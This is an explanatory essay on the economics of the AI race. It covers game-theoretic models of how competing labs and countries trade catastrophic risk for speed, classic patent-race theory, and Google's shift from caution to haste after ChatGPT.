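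The company should accept more risk if taking its shortcut would keep a rival from taking one. Suppose that if the company holds back, a rival will take a shortcut with a 10 percent chance of ruining everyone, but that if the company goes first, the rival won't take one. Holding back is then worth only $180 million, and the company should accept a risk of up to 16 percent. If the two shortcuts are equally dangerous, the risk is the same whether or not the company holds back, so any improvement in its odds of winning justifies going ahead.

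Tan models this case in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Two countries are racing to deploy AGI. Suppose AGI is worth 100 to the country that deploys first and nothing to the other, and deploying costs 10. There is a 60 percent chance that it is safe, and a catastrophe would mean a loss of 500 for each country. Deploying first then has an expected payoff of −150, while letting the other country go first has one of −200. Each country therefore prefers to deploy, even though both expect to lose. If a catastrophe did 5,000 in damage to each country instead, the payoffs would be −1,950 and −2,000, and the advantage of going first would still be 50. Tan calls the range of cases where this happens the "suicide region", and it widens as the catastrophe gets worse.

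Believing that a rival is less careful strengthens the incentive to go first. If each country thinks its own AGI has a 60 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 50 percent, the advantage of going first doubles from 50 to 100. If a catastrophe would mean a loss of 5,000, the advantage is 550. Tan calls the extra amount a "saviour premium". It is largest for whoever is most worried about catastrophe, and both sides can believe they are the safer one, although they cannot both be right.

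In these examples both countries would be better off if neither deployed, which would give each a payoff of zero. Tan leaves that option out by assuming that the race is already under way and that if one country waits, its rival will deploy. Tan contrasts this with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which countries choose before the race begins and can both hold back if the expected loss from catastrophe exceeds the advantage of going first. The disagreement is about whether the rival would really go ahead, which Tan's model cannot settle because it assumes the rival would. Sharing the prize would help even under Tan's assumptions. In the first example, the incentive to go first disappears if the loser gets about 42 percent of the benefits.

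Anthropic has used a version of this argument. In February 2026, it dropped a pledge to pause development if its models' capabilities far outstripped safety research, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. In the new policy, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, Anthropic warns that if one developer paused while others moved on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". If the others would run the same risks either way, this is the first case, and the risk Anthropic adds still counts in full. But Anthropic also says in the policy that a developer that fell behind would lose its ability to do safety research. If that research makes everyone's models safer, staying in the race could lower the total danger, though a lab that cared only about profit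 could give the same reasons.

Some lab leaders have said they would slow down if others did. Fudenberg and Koh quote Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, who was asked in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he answered. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said an enforceable deal would be very hard to reach. By September, executives and researchers wanted governments, rivals and outside institutions to restrain the whole field, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

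### Transparency and trust

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, such restraint would require each firm to see immediately when the other stops and to know that the other is rational. Neither would then go past the point where a firm level with its rival would stop, because a firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and will have no reason to go on alone.

When news travels slowly, a firm that stops falls behind while its unaware rival keeps going and prolongs the danger. If the delay is long enough, racing forever becomes an *equilibrium*, a pattern in which neither firm can do better by changing only its own plan, and disaster is then certain. Other equilibria, in which both firms stop, still exist. In a numerical example where the hazard is twice the rate at which development raises profit, racing forever is an equilibrium only if the average delay exceeds 15 periods. This threshold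 is lower when development is more profitable or the owners are more impatient. When news is fast enough, both firms stop in every equilibrium, but they overshoot roughly in proportion to the delay.

Distrust does more damage. Suppose each firm thinks its rival may never stop racing. If the firms trust each other too little, both race until disaster in every equilibrium, even if both are rational. With more trust, they can stop together on a known date, but they can also end up racing. If trust is high enough, a firm is willing to stop first, and the chance that two rational firms race forever falls quickly as trust rises.

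Faster news of whether a rival has stopped can raise the risk of disaster before it lowers it. In the same numerical example, suppose each firm sees only a 9 percent chance that its rival is the kind that would ever stop. If news takes three periods on average, stopping together is an equilibrium, because a firm that keeps racing to check whether its rival has stopped runs a large risk while it waits. If news takes one period, that risk is small enough that both firms prefer to check first, so neither stops and every equilibrium ends in disaster. If news takes half a period, a firm is willing to stop first, because a rational rival will follow soon enough. A modest improvement in how closely labs can watch each other could therefore do harm if they trust each other very little. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the level of trust or the delay in news for real labs.

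### Impatient owners

In the simplest case, owners' impatience does not affect how much risk they will accept. Suppose the bridge earns $10 million a year and the patent would earn $30 million a year, both forever. At an interest rate of 10 percent, they are worth $100 million and $300 million. At 20 percent, each is worth half as much. The acceptable hazard is 7.0 percent at either rate. The discount rate likewise drops out of Fudenberg and Koh's main rule, because the next step raises all future profits by the same proportion and a disaster ends all of them.

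Impatience matters when the gains and losses come at different times. If the patent would pay nothing for the first five years, raising the interest rate from 10 to 20 percent lowers the acceptable hazard from 5.4 to 4.1 percent, because the higher rate shrinks the distant prize more than the tolls. If instead the profits start at once and the disaster would strike only after ten years, the same increase in the interest rate raises the acceptable hazard from 18 to 43 percent. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reaches an extreme version of this result for a government that weighs everyone's welfare. With enough discounting, immediate gains from faster growth can outweigh even certain extinction later.

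Speed also brings profits forward, which is worth a little at ordinary discount rates even if it does not help a firm win. Gan assumes a rate of 0.25 percent a month. At that rate, getting the same profits a month sooner justifies only about a quarter of a percentage point of extra risk.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the danger usually grows as the firms get further ahead of safety research. When it does, patience makes pacing easier to sustain, because patient owners give more weight to the worse dangers that come later. If the danger is the same however far ahead the firms are, patience has no effect.

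A danger that persists after development stops can act like impatience. Suppose a new product would raise the bridge company's $10 million yearly profit by 6 percent but permanently add one percentage point to its yearly risk of ruin. If the company was safe before, its value falls from $100 million to about $95 million, so it should refuse. If it already ran a 20 percent risk of ruin every year, its value rises slightly, from $26.7 million to $27.0 million, and it should accept. Fudenberg and Koh call this the "nothing left to lose" effect. In their main model, a higher hazard always makes firms stop sooner, but when the danger lasts, raising the hazard by the same amount at every stage makes them go further. By this logic, a lab whose leaders think existing AI systems pose a serious yearly risk of ending the company would have less reason to avoid adding to that risk.

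## What rivalry for one prize adds

A firm's odds of winning depend on its rivals' choices as well as its own speed. Suppose an accident in any one of the three drug trials would discredit the whole class of drugs and ruin all three developers. A developer that alone skips its safety trial raises its value from $100 million to $114 million, as before. If all three skip it, each again has a one-in-three chance of the patent, and the chance of no accident is about 86 percent. Each developer is then worth about $86 million, compared with $100 million if none had skipped the trial.

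### Races for a patent

Economists have modelled such contests since the 1970s. *Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979) studies firms that invest in research without knowing which of them will succeed first. A set of notes on the paper, *Loury (1979)*, derives each firm's chance of winning as its share of the industry's total research effort.

In a simple contest of this form, ignoring the date of the discovery, spending depends on the gap between what winners and losers earn, not on the industry's total earnings. If three drug firms compete for a $300 million patent, each does best to spend about $67 million, for a total of $200 million. Now suppose the two losers could each earn $200 million from drugs of their own. All three firms are better off, yet each spends only about $22 million, because winning is worth just $100 million more than losing.

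Much of this spending is wasteful from the industry's point of view, since every percentage point one developer gains in its odds of winning is lost by the other two. Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, found that competition in research increases innovation, possibly beyond the level that is best for society, and that research can be too fast.

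In the extreme case, the *all-pay auction*, every bidder pays its bid and the highest bidder always wins the prize. If two firms bid for the $300 million patent, neither can settle on a fixed amount, because a rival that expected it would bid slightly more. In equilibrium, each firm picks its bid at random, with every amount from zero to $300 million equally likely. Each pays $150 million on average, so their combined bids average the full value of the patent and neither firm expects a profit. In an AI race, firms bid partly by taking risks instead of spending money, and the other firms bear those risks too.

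Firms sometimes drop out of a race before anyone wins. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, by Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, describes a race in which research would be profitable for one firm, but two firms would both lose money if they carried on until one succeeded. If the follower can never overtake, it drops out at once, however small the leader's head start, because both firms know that the follower would have to give up later. If the follower can jump ahead through a lucky discovery, or by speeding up before the leader notices, both may compete hard.

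The size of the lead also affects effort. In *Racing with Uncertainty*, Harris and Vickers (1987) found that the leader makes more effort than the follower and that effort rises as the gap between them narrows. In their earlier model without that uncertainty, *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (1985), the eventual winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival.

These results about effort only appear to conflict with the earlier finding that a firm that is behind should accept more risk. A follower with little chance of winning has less reason to pay for research, but it also has less to lose from a dangerous shortcut. Whether a trailing lab gives up or takes more risk therefore depends on whether catching up would mainly require more spending or less caution.

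### Cutting safety to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which teams compete by giving up safety. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between zero and µ, and chooses a safety level between zero and one. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. If that team chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70 percent chance of working and a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster.

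Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team gets 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e is the team's *enmity* towards its rivals. When e is zero, teams don't mind who wins and none cuts safety, but when e is one, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are n teams and none of them knows anybody's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety level by a small amount x raises its chance of winning by x/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth e times the safety level. The cost is extra danger if the team wins, which it does with probability 1/n. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives

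risk of disaster = 1 − µ / (e × n)

or zero if µ is at least e × n. With two teams, full enmity and a µ of 1.5, the risk is 25 percent. Halving the enmity removes it entirely, while going from two teams to five raises it to 70 percent.

In this example, the risk rises from 25 to 50 percent if each of the two teams knows its own capability. It rises to 52 percent if both capabilities are public, because a leader with a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. With half the enmity, however, the risk is lower when capabilities are public (30 percent) than when each team knows only its own (33 percent).

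Adding teams usually raises the risk, but it can lower it when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. With a µ of 5 and an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3.0 to 1.3 percent. Only weak teams cut corners in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

Armstrong and colleagues assume that only the winner can cause a disaster, so a losing team's carelessness harms nobody. This is a strong assumption for AI labs, several of which could have dangerous models at the same time. It also makes losing less damaging to a team than in an all-pay auction, since a team suffers from its lack of safety only if it wins.

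### The hurdle for one more month

In Gan's model, by contrast, every lab's development adds to the danger, and a catastrophe at any lab ends profits for all of them. While the three labs are level, each has an expected payoff of 2, with 1 coming from the baseline value it keeps by surviving and 1 from its chance at the prize.

If one lab takes a month longer than its two rivals, its profits arrive a month later, which lowers their value by 0.25 percent. Its chance of winning the prize also falls from 33.3 to 31.7 percent, which lowers its expected value from 2 to about 1.95, or by 2.5 percent. The delay therefore costs the lab 2.75 percent of its expected value.

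In return, safety researchers have an extra month to make later models less dangerous. Gan calls the benefit the *value of a month*, meaning the amount by which the total hazard over the whole development period falls when all the labs take a month longer. If one of the three labs waits alone, the hazard falls by a third as much. The lab should therefore wait only if a third of the value of a month is more than 2.75 percent, so the value of a month must be above about 8.3 percent.

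With N labs, a discount rate of r, a contest sensitivity of k and a prize share of s, this hurdle is

N × r + k × (N − 1) × s

In Gan's baseline, N is 3, r is 0.25 percent a month, k is 7.5 percent a month and s is one half. With these values, the first term is 0.75 percent and the second, which comes from the contest for the prize, is 7.5 percent.

If a common rule made all three labs wait, no lab's odds of winning would change, and together they would take the whole fall in hazard into account. They would accept any delay worth more than 0.25 percent a month, a thirty-third of the 8.3 percent hurdle they apply when racing. At full speed, where the baseline probability of catastrophe is 75 percent, labs acting separately would reject a month's delay unless it lowered that probability to about 73 percent or less.

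Gan's 8.3 percent comes from a calibration, not from observations of real labs. The baseline assumes that labs race with half their compute in capability research, and a month is worth 8.3 percent at that speed. Gan chose the contest sensitivity that would make labs stop at half. The calibration therefore shows how strong the contest must be to explain racing at the assumed speed, given the assumed danger.

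### Changing only the prize share

A more direct test keeps the contest sensitivity fixed and changes the prize share. Gan's model then gives these results:

| Case | Hurdle per month | Compute for capability research | Time to finish | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule for all labs | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| No reward for speed | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
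| Prize share of 25% | 4.5% | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| Prize share of 50% | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Prize share of 75% | 12.0% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

Risk rises most at low prize shares. Going from no reward for speed to a prize share of 25 percent adds 37 percentage points to the probability of catastrophe, while going from 50 to 75 percent adds only six. A market could therefore be far from winner-take-all and still give labs a strong reason to hurry. Research has diminishing returns in the model, so raising its share of compute from 8 to 50 percent saves only 11 months.

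The hurdle depends on the contest sensitivity multiplied by the prize share, so halving either one has the same effect. An observer who saw labs racing could not tell whether the prize was huge but speed did little to win it, or the prize was smaller and speed mattered more. As with the bridge company, multiplying both the prize and the baseline value by ten would leave the hurdle unchanged.

The bottom row also shows a weakness in the model. Labs always spend 5 percent of their compute on safety, so a lab that puts 95 percent into capability research has none left for customers. This doesn't reduce the lab's payoff in the model, which comes only at the end and leaves out current revenue from services. A real lab that stopped serving customers would lose that revenue at once, and perhaps its ability to pay for compute. The model may therefore overstate how much compute labs would put into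 capability research, although revenue could also encourage that research if better models attract more customers.

The hurdle also rises with the number of labs, from 5.0 percent a month for two to 10.6 percent for four. Two labs put 11 percent of their compute into research, with a 53 percent probability of catastrophe, while four put in the maximum of 95 percent. These figures are for the case where adding a lab doesn't change the total hazard at a given speed. If each lab instead brings its own fixed hazard, the part of the hurdle that comes from the contest peaks at three labs, and adding more can slow each lab down. Total risk still rises with every lab added, up to five, the most that Gan tested.

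### How much of the haste comes from the prize

The labs in Gan's model go faster than they would under a common rule because they compete for a prize and because each ignores the damage that its haste does to the others' profits. Removing the contest first cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the way to the common rule's 6 percent. If each lab first has to count the full hazard it adds, the probability falls to 33 percent with the contest still running, and removing the contest then closes the remaining 39 percent of the gap. Averaged over the two orders, removing the contest closes 65 percent of the gap.

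The answer depends on the order because the two forces multiply each other. A lab that counts only a third of the danger needs a fall in hazard three times as large to make up for any loss in its odds of winning. Labs put 0.33 percent of compute into research without the contest and 3.1 percent without the neglected danger. They race at 50 percent only when both forces are present.

The contest also matters less when AI is less dangerous. The 75 percent probability of catastrophe at full speed is a judgement, taken from an example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan repeats the exercise with 25 percent. Racing at half of compute then requires a hurdle of only 1.7 percent a month, and the gap between racing and the common rule shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. The contest accounts for 69 percent of the gap if it is counted first, 20 percent if it is counted second and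 44 percent on average.

If the risk at full speed is below about 12 percent, labs would exceed the assumed speed even without competing for a prize, because a month's delay would reduce the risk too little to justify waiting for their profits. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers report median risks of 5 to 10 percent, although those figures are not conditional on development at full speed, so they should be lower than the risk at that speed. A lab whose leaders thought the risk at full speed was only 5 to 10 percent would hurry even without rivals.

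### Rules, pledges and shared findings

A common rule makes such a difference in the model because it leaves each lab's odds of winning unchanged. Even a rule that can delay development by at most 12 months lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 47 percent. If one lab alone cuts research to 0.06 percent of its compute, the level under the common rule, its rivals cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent. The probability of catastrophe then falls only to 57 percent, which is 27 percent of the reduction from binding all three labs to that level.

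When one lab slows down, its rivals may slow down or speed up. If the labs start level, a little restraint by one makes the others slow down when the prize is large compared with the baseline value, and speed up when it is small. Gan's baseline is exactly on the boundary between these cases, so a little restraint has no immediate effect on the rivals. They slow down in the example only because the restraint is so large.

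Publishing every capability finding immediately would work as well as a common rule. No lab could get ahead, so the contest would disappear. Each lab's research would also bring forward everyone's arrival and raise everyone's hazard by the same proportion, so a lab would weigh the full danger against the full gain in time. Real releases fall short of this because labs publish late and keep some research private. Foreign rivals can also use what labs publish.

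In September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to internal controls on their models, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor and an independent board committee to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and does not limit speed. Gan concludes that it would not slow the race, because each lab would still gain just as much from being early.

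The accord could still reduce the danger by making labs do more for safety. Gan tests this by making every lab spend 25 percent of its compute on safety instead of 5 percent. Racing labs respond by raising capability research to the remaining 75 percent of compute, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 54 percent. With the same safety spending and a common rule on speed, the probability would be about 4 percent. If audits made safety research more productive instead, labs would cancel roughly a quarter to a third of the improvement by going faster. The model does not cover how well the audits themselves would work.

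### When winning is worth less than nothing

The common rule in Gan's model maximises the labs' own profits, which a catastrophe can at worst reduce to zero. If a catastrophe would be worse than that, firms may race even for a prize they expect to regret winning.

In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, firms can expect to gain from achieving AGI as long as the market is below a critical size. Above that size, they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. Dziuda, a co-author, explains in a UChicago Harris article (2026) that a catastrophe would harm a firm whether or not it had joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

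The effect of giving each firm more resources also changes at the critical size. AGI always arrives sooner, but the risk of catastrophe may rise or fall. Dziuda says that in markets with few competitors, extra resources can make development safer because firms have enough for both speed and safety. In that case, a limit on computing power could do harm. The economists are also more hopeful than Gan about a single firm's promise to slow down. If the promise is credible, they expect rivals to slow as well, possibly leaving every firm better off. This could explain why executives who are racing also ask for regulation, since common limits would relieve the pressure on all of them.

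Tan considers the value of waiting. *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* sets out the standard argument that a firm facing an uncertain and irreversible investment can gain from delay, because it may learn more and can still invest later. According to Tan, research on R&D races has found that enough uncertainty can make both rivals hold back, like marathon runners who pace each other before the sprint.

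In Tan's earlier example, AGI is worth 100, deployment costs 10 and a catastrophe costs 500. If one year of safety research gives the example's 60 percent chance that AGI is safe, five years give a 99 percent chance, because each further year on Tan's learning curve removes 60 percent of the remaining danger. Leaving aside the cost of delay, a developer without rivals would lose 150 on average by deploying after one year and gain about 84 by deploying after five.

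A rival that is about to deploy takes this option away. After one year, a developer on its own should deploy only if AGI is worth more than 350. If a rival will otherwise deploy, going first is better when AGI is worth more than about 17. The suicide region lies between these values, and a worse catastrophe raises only the upper one. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a country that holds back can expect to survive, so a more destructive war is a stronger deterrent.

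But Tan does not price the option to wait, leaving that to later research. The model also fits the last days before a deployment better than it fits a race lasting years, in which each side could respond to the other's restraint.

### When firms can answer each other's restraint

Fudenberg and Koh ask in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* whether firms that care only about profit could pace themselves without a government. Their two firms can change speed at any time, and a firm that pauses can start again, unlike in *Racing to Ruin*. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and disaster is possible only while the more capable firm is ahead of that research.

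Suppose two firms start level with each other and with safety research. A year of full-speed development raises a firm's own profit by 20 percent and lowers its rival's by 15 percent, so if both race, each firm's profit grows by about 5 percent a year. Safety research moves at half of full speed. If both firms keep level with it, their profits grow by 2.5 percent a year and there is no danger. For simplicity, the yearly hazard is the same however far ahead of safety research the firms are.

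Their main theorem concerns strategies that depend only on the firms' current positions. It gives three ranges for the hazard, with these boundaries in the example:

| Yearly hazard when ahead of safety | Is racing by both firms an equilibrium? | Is pacing by both firms an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2.5% | Yes | No: firms cannot sustain permanent pacing |
| From 2.5% to 10% | Yes | Yes |
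| Above 10% | No | Yes |

When the hazard from racing is below 2.5 percent, the extra growth is worth more than the danger, so either firm would abandon a shared slow pace. Between 2.5 and 10 percent, both firms would be better off if both kept to the slow pace. But a firm that slows while its rival races gives up 10 percent a year in growth to avoid a smaller hazard, so if each expects the other to race, both do. Above 10 percent, a firm in the lead gains by slowing for a while even if its rival never does, so the firms no longer both race all the time.

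In general, the boundaries are (1 − g) × (a − b) and (1 − g) × a, where a is the rate at which full-speed development raises a firm's own profit, b is the rate at which it lowers the rival's profit, and g is the speed of safety research as a fraction of full speed. When the hazard grows with the distance from safety, Fudenberg and Koh use an *effective hazard*, the constant hazard that would make racing just as valuable to a firm that starts level with safety.

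When the hazard is high, the theorem rules out the equilibrium in which both firms race whatever happens, but it doesn't rule out every other equilibrium, so it doesn't show that firms must pace. Even under the pacing strategy, what a leader does depends on where it starts. A leader not too far ahead of safety may pause, but one that is very far ahead races forever, because waiting for safety to catch up would sacrifice too much growth and leave it exposed to danger in the meantime. An agreement that would have worked early in a race might therefore fail later.

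Fudenberg and Koh also show that when hazards are low, firms race forever in every equilibrium, even if they can respond to everything that has happened so far. This stronger result requires very impatient owners. In the example, the discount rate and the hazard would have to add up to more than 125 percent a year.

Harsher rivalry makes pacing easier to sustain in one respect. If a rival's progress lowered a firm's profit by 5 percent a year instead of 15, racing together would be more profitable, and the lower boundary would rise from 2.5 to 7.5 percent. As the race gets closer to pure business stealing, the firms gain less by racing together and can more readily agree to stop. The upper boundary doesn't move, so harsher rivalry also widens the range in which either equilibrium is possible.

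A greater danger encourages restraint here but not in Tan's model, because the models differ in how much of the danger one firm can control. Tan's developer cannot reduce it by waiting, because the rival will deploy anyway. Each of Gan's three labs controls a third of it. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the danger depends on the most advanced model, so a leader can reduce it alone by pausing, until its rival catches up. Gan's labs also choose one research share for the whole period and cannot punish a rival that breaks a promise, whereas each of Fudenberg and Koh's firms can pace itself for as long as the other does and race forever if the other stops.

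That threat depends on how soon a firm notices its rival's progress. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a firm sees this progress only when the rival deploys a model, and that profits and danger also begin at deployment. A longer delay before deployment lets a firm build a bigger lead before the other responds. In the example, with a discount rate of 10 percent and a yearly hazard of 5 percent, firms can sustain pacing with a delay of up to 4.7 years. With a hazard of 3 percent, the limit is about 11 months. Above the upper boundary, they can sustain pacing at any delay.

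Fudenberg and Koh suggest shortening the delay by letting an outside evaluator, such as the nonprofit METR, track a lab's unreleased models. Racing by both firms remains an equilibrium at every delay they consider, so even with a shorter delay, each firm would hold back only if it expected the other to do the same.

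## When a rival's success would destroy current profits

In the races described so far, a firm that loses keeps the profits it already had. The bridge company keeps collecting tolls no matter who gets the drug patent. But a rival's invention can take customers from a firm's existing product, so the firm's current profits depend on who wins. Economists have long debated whether this makes an established firm slower or faster than a newcomer.

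### Why a secure monopolist gains less from an invention

In *Allocation of Resources for Invention*, Arrow (1962) compared what an invention is worth to a monopolist with what it is worth to an inventor who licenses it to a competitive industry. Suppose cement costs $60 a ton to make, and a town would take 100 tons a day if it were free and one ton less for each dollar added to the price per ton. A monopolist earns the most by charging $80, which sells 20 tons for a profit of $400 a day. With a new kiln that cuts the cost to $40 a ton, it would charge $70, sell 30 tons and make $900 a day, so the kiln is worth $500 a day to the monopolist.

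If many firms compete instead, the price is $60 and they sell 40 tons. An inventor who owns the kiln can charge them a royalty of up to $20 a ton. If the royalty were higher, they would go back to the old method. At $20 a ton, the inventor earns $800 a day, $300 more than the monopolist would gain. A much better kiln that cut costs to $10 a ton would earn the inventor $2,025 a day but add only $1,625 to the monopolist's profit. That $400 difference equals the monopolist's original daily profit. Economists call this the *replacement effect*, because part of the monopolist's new profit only replaces its old profit.

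Arrow assumed that only the monopolist could invent. He thought a temporary monopoly, which newcomers can challenge with their own innovations, was closer to competition. The replacement effect is therefore strongest for a firm whose rents are secure.

### Why a threatened monopolist has more to lose

Richard Gilbert and David Newbery dropped that assumption in 1982. In their model, a monopolist and a newcomer compete for a patent, and whoever invests more in research gets it. *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (Gilbert, 2006) compares the model to an auction.

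Suppose the patent covers the $40 kiln. A newcomer that wins it can charge just under $60, take the whole market and make $800 a day, while the monopolist makes nothing. The newcomer would pay up to $800 for each day of the patent. The monopolist would pay up to $900, because it makes that much if it wins and nothing if it loses. It can outbid the newcomer because a single seller with the new kiln makes more than two competing sellers make between them. With the $10 kiln, the monopolist can't outbid the newcomer. Both firms would pay up to $2,025, because the old kiln is too expensive to limit what a newcomer could charge.

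The $40 kiln is worth $500 a day to Arrow's monopolist, which would go on making $400 if it did nothing. It is worth $900 to Gilbert and Newbery's monopolist because it would otherwise lose that $400 to the newcomer.

An established firm rarely knows which of these situations it is in. Suppose it thinks there is a chance q that a rival will get the kiln if it holds back. The kiln is then worth 500 + 400q dollars a day to the firm. If q is 10 percent, that is $540, well below the $800 it is worth to the newcomer. The established firm values the kiln more than the newcomer does only if q is above 75 percent. News about rivals can therefore make a slow firm hurry, even if its own business and technology have not changed.

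Gilbert and Newbery's result also requires that the biggest investor be nearly certain to win, that the patent be the only way into the market, and that a newcomer that wins be unable to sell the monopolist exclusive rights. In practice, large firms often buy innovative start-ups, as Shapiro (2012) notes in *Competition and Innovation*, so an incumbent can sometimes let others do the inventing and pay for the result.

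Jennifer Reinganum found in 1983 that uncertainty about research can restore Arrow's conclusion. When spending only improves the odds of a discovery, and the discovery would make the old product obsolete, the monopolist invests less than the newcomer. The monopolist is in less of a hurry because it keeps earning its old profits until someone makes the discovery. But Gilbert notes that if the old product remains a close substitute for the new one, the monopolist may invest more than twice as much as a potential entrant.

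Arrow's argument is also about cheaper ways to make an existing product, but a chatbot is a new product that a search company could sell alongside its old one. *Product Innovation Incentives* shows that in that case a monopolist can have more reason to innovate than a newcomer that would have to compete with the old product. In its model, this happens when the new product is better than the old one.

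### Profits before and after an innovation

*Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) makes the same comparison for firms that already compete with each other. A firm's incentive to innovate is its rents after innovating minus its rents before. More competition can lower both, and it strengthens the incentive if the rents before innovating fall further.

Suppose two cement makers both use the old kiln. Each makes $200 a day if they quietly share the market and nothing if they fight a price war. The first to get the $40 kiln makes $800 a day in either case. Getting it first therefore adds $600 a day to a firm's profit if the two were sharing the market, but $800 if they were in a price war. Aghion and colleagues call this extra motive to innovate "escaping competition", and it is strongest among firms at a similar technological level.

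Fierce competition encourages evenly matched firms to pull ahead, but it discourages a firm that has fallen behind from catching up. A cement maker with the old kiln that catches up with a rival that has the $40 kiln gains $450 a day if the two then share the market, but nothing if they compete fiercely.

Aghion and colleagues tested this on 311 companies listed on the London Stock Exchange between 1973 and 1994. They measured innovation by patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, and competition by how thin an industry's profit margins were. Patenting rose with competition up to a point and then fell. Because innovation can also change how competitive an industry is, they used privatisations, merger investigations and the European single market as outside sources of change in competition, and found the same pattern. When they measured innovation by research spending instead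 of patents, the pattern was similar but not statistically significant.

These data measure how much firms invent, not how much risk they take to do it. A firm with more to gain from an invention might hire more researchers without skipping any safety tests. Finding out how much risk it would accept requires including the profits it could lose to a rival in the calculation of the acceptable hazard.

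### Threatened profits as part of the prize

Suppose the bridge company, with tolls worth $100 million, is competing with two rivals for the right to dig a tunnel under the same river. Winning would add $30 million to its value. It has a one-in-three chance of winning, and a dangerous shortcut would raise that chance by five percentage points. If a rival wins, drivers switch to the tunnel and the company loses a fraction f of its tolls.

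The company keeps (1 − f)B whoever wins, as long as it survives. Winning instead of losing is now worth Π + fB, because it brings in the new profit and also saves the threatened tolls. Using these amounts in the earlier formula gives

acceptable hazard = d × (Π + fB) / ((1 − f)B + (p + d) × (Π + fB))

If half the tolls would disappear, winning makes a difference of $80 million. The shortcut adds 5 percent of that, or $4 million, and brings the company's value to $80.7 million. The acceptable hazard is 4/80.7, or 5.0 percent. The table repeats the calculation for other cases, always with a prize of $30 million:

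| Value of tolls | No tolls lost if a rival wins | Half lost | All lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 1.3% | 5.0% | 13.0% |
| $1 billion | 0.1% | 3.8% | 13.0% |

If a rival's tunnel would take all the tolls, the company accepts as much risk as a firm with no tolls. The tolls become part of the prize instead of secure rents, so making them ten times larger doesn't make the company more careful. Even if half the tolls would survive, a company with $1 billion in tolls accepts about 25 times as much risk as it would if they were all safe.

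The threat also makes the company less valuable. Before taking the shortcut, the company with $100 million in tolls is worth $110 million if none of the tolls are at risk and only $43 million if all of them are. A fall in an established company's share price could therefore be a sign that the company has more reason to hurry.

A company can also benefit when a rival wins, for example if it owns shares in the rival. If a rival's tunnel would raise the bridge company's value by $20 million, winning is worth only $10 million more than losing, and the acceptable hazard falls from 1.3 to 0.4 percent.

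### Google before and after ChatGPT

For years, Google's search business looked much like Arrow's secure monopoly. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) describes its earlier finding that Google illegally maintained monopolies in general search and search text advertising through exclusive deals to distribute its search engine. Google also had a head start in AI. In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) call Google the obvious candidate for AI monopolist in 2017, when it had money and computing power and had just invented the transformer, the design that underlies modern language models.

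Google made little use of that lead. Its co-founder Sergey Brin said in December 2025 that the company had not taken the transformer seriously enough, had invested too little in computing power for it, and was "too scared to bring it to people because chatbots say dumb things" (transcript of Stanford eCorner's *Google Origins and AI Futures*, 2025).

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. Google already had a conversational model called LaMDA, and Newsio (2022) reports that employees asked at a company meeting in December whether Google had missed an opportunity. Jeff Dean, the long-time head of Google's AI division, said that Google had similar capabilities but faced greater "reputational risk" if it gave people wrong information, so it was moving "more conservatively than a small startup", according to Slashdot's *Google Execs Warn Company's Reputation Could Suffer If It Moves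 Too Fast*. This is close to the charter-value argument, because Google, unlike a start-up, had a trusted and profitable product that a bad chatbot could damage.

Within weeks, Google was hurrying. Fortune (2023) describes an internal memo, reported around the start of February, in which Google asked one of its AI teams to "prioritize working on a response to ChatGPT". That month Google demonstrated its chatbot Bard in a presentation that Mollman (2023) calls "demoralizing". A year later, Google's Gemini model produced historically inaccurate pictures of people. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024) reports that Brin blamed this mostly on "not thorough testing". Search Engine Land's *Head of Google Search* reports that Liz Reid, the head of search, has since told staff that occasional problems will not stop Google from developing AI search features, though she also promised extensive testing.

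The likelihood of Google losing its search profits can explain the change, but the size of those profits cannot, because its search business was huge both before and after ChatGPT. In September 2025, Judge Amit Mehta, who heard the search case, wrote that companies were developing AI products "that pose a threat to the primacy of traditional internet search", as quoted in Cloudwards' *Google Avoids Harshest Measures In Landmark Antitrust Case*. In the bridge example's terms, ChatGPT raised f, the fraction of existing profits that a rival's victory would destroy.

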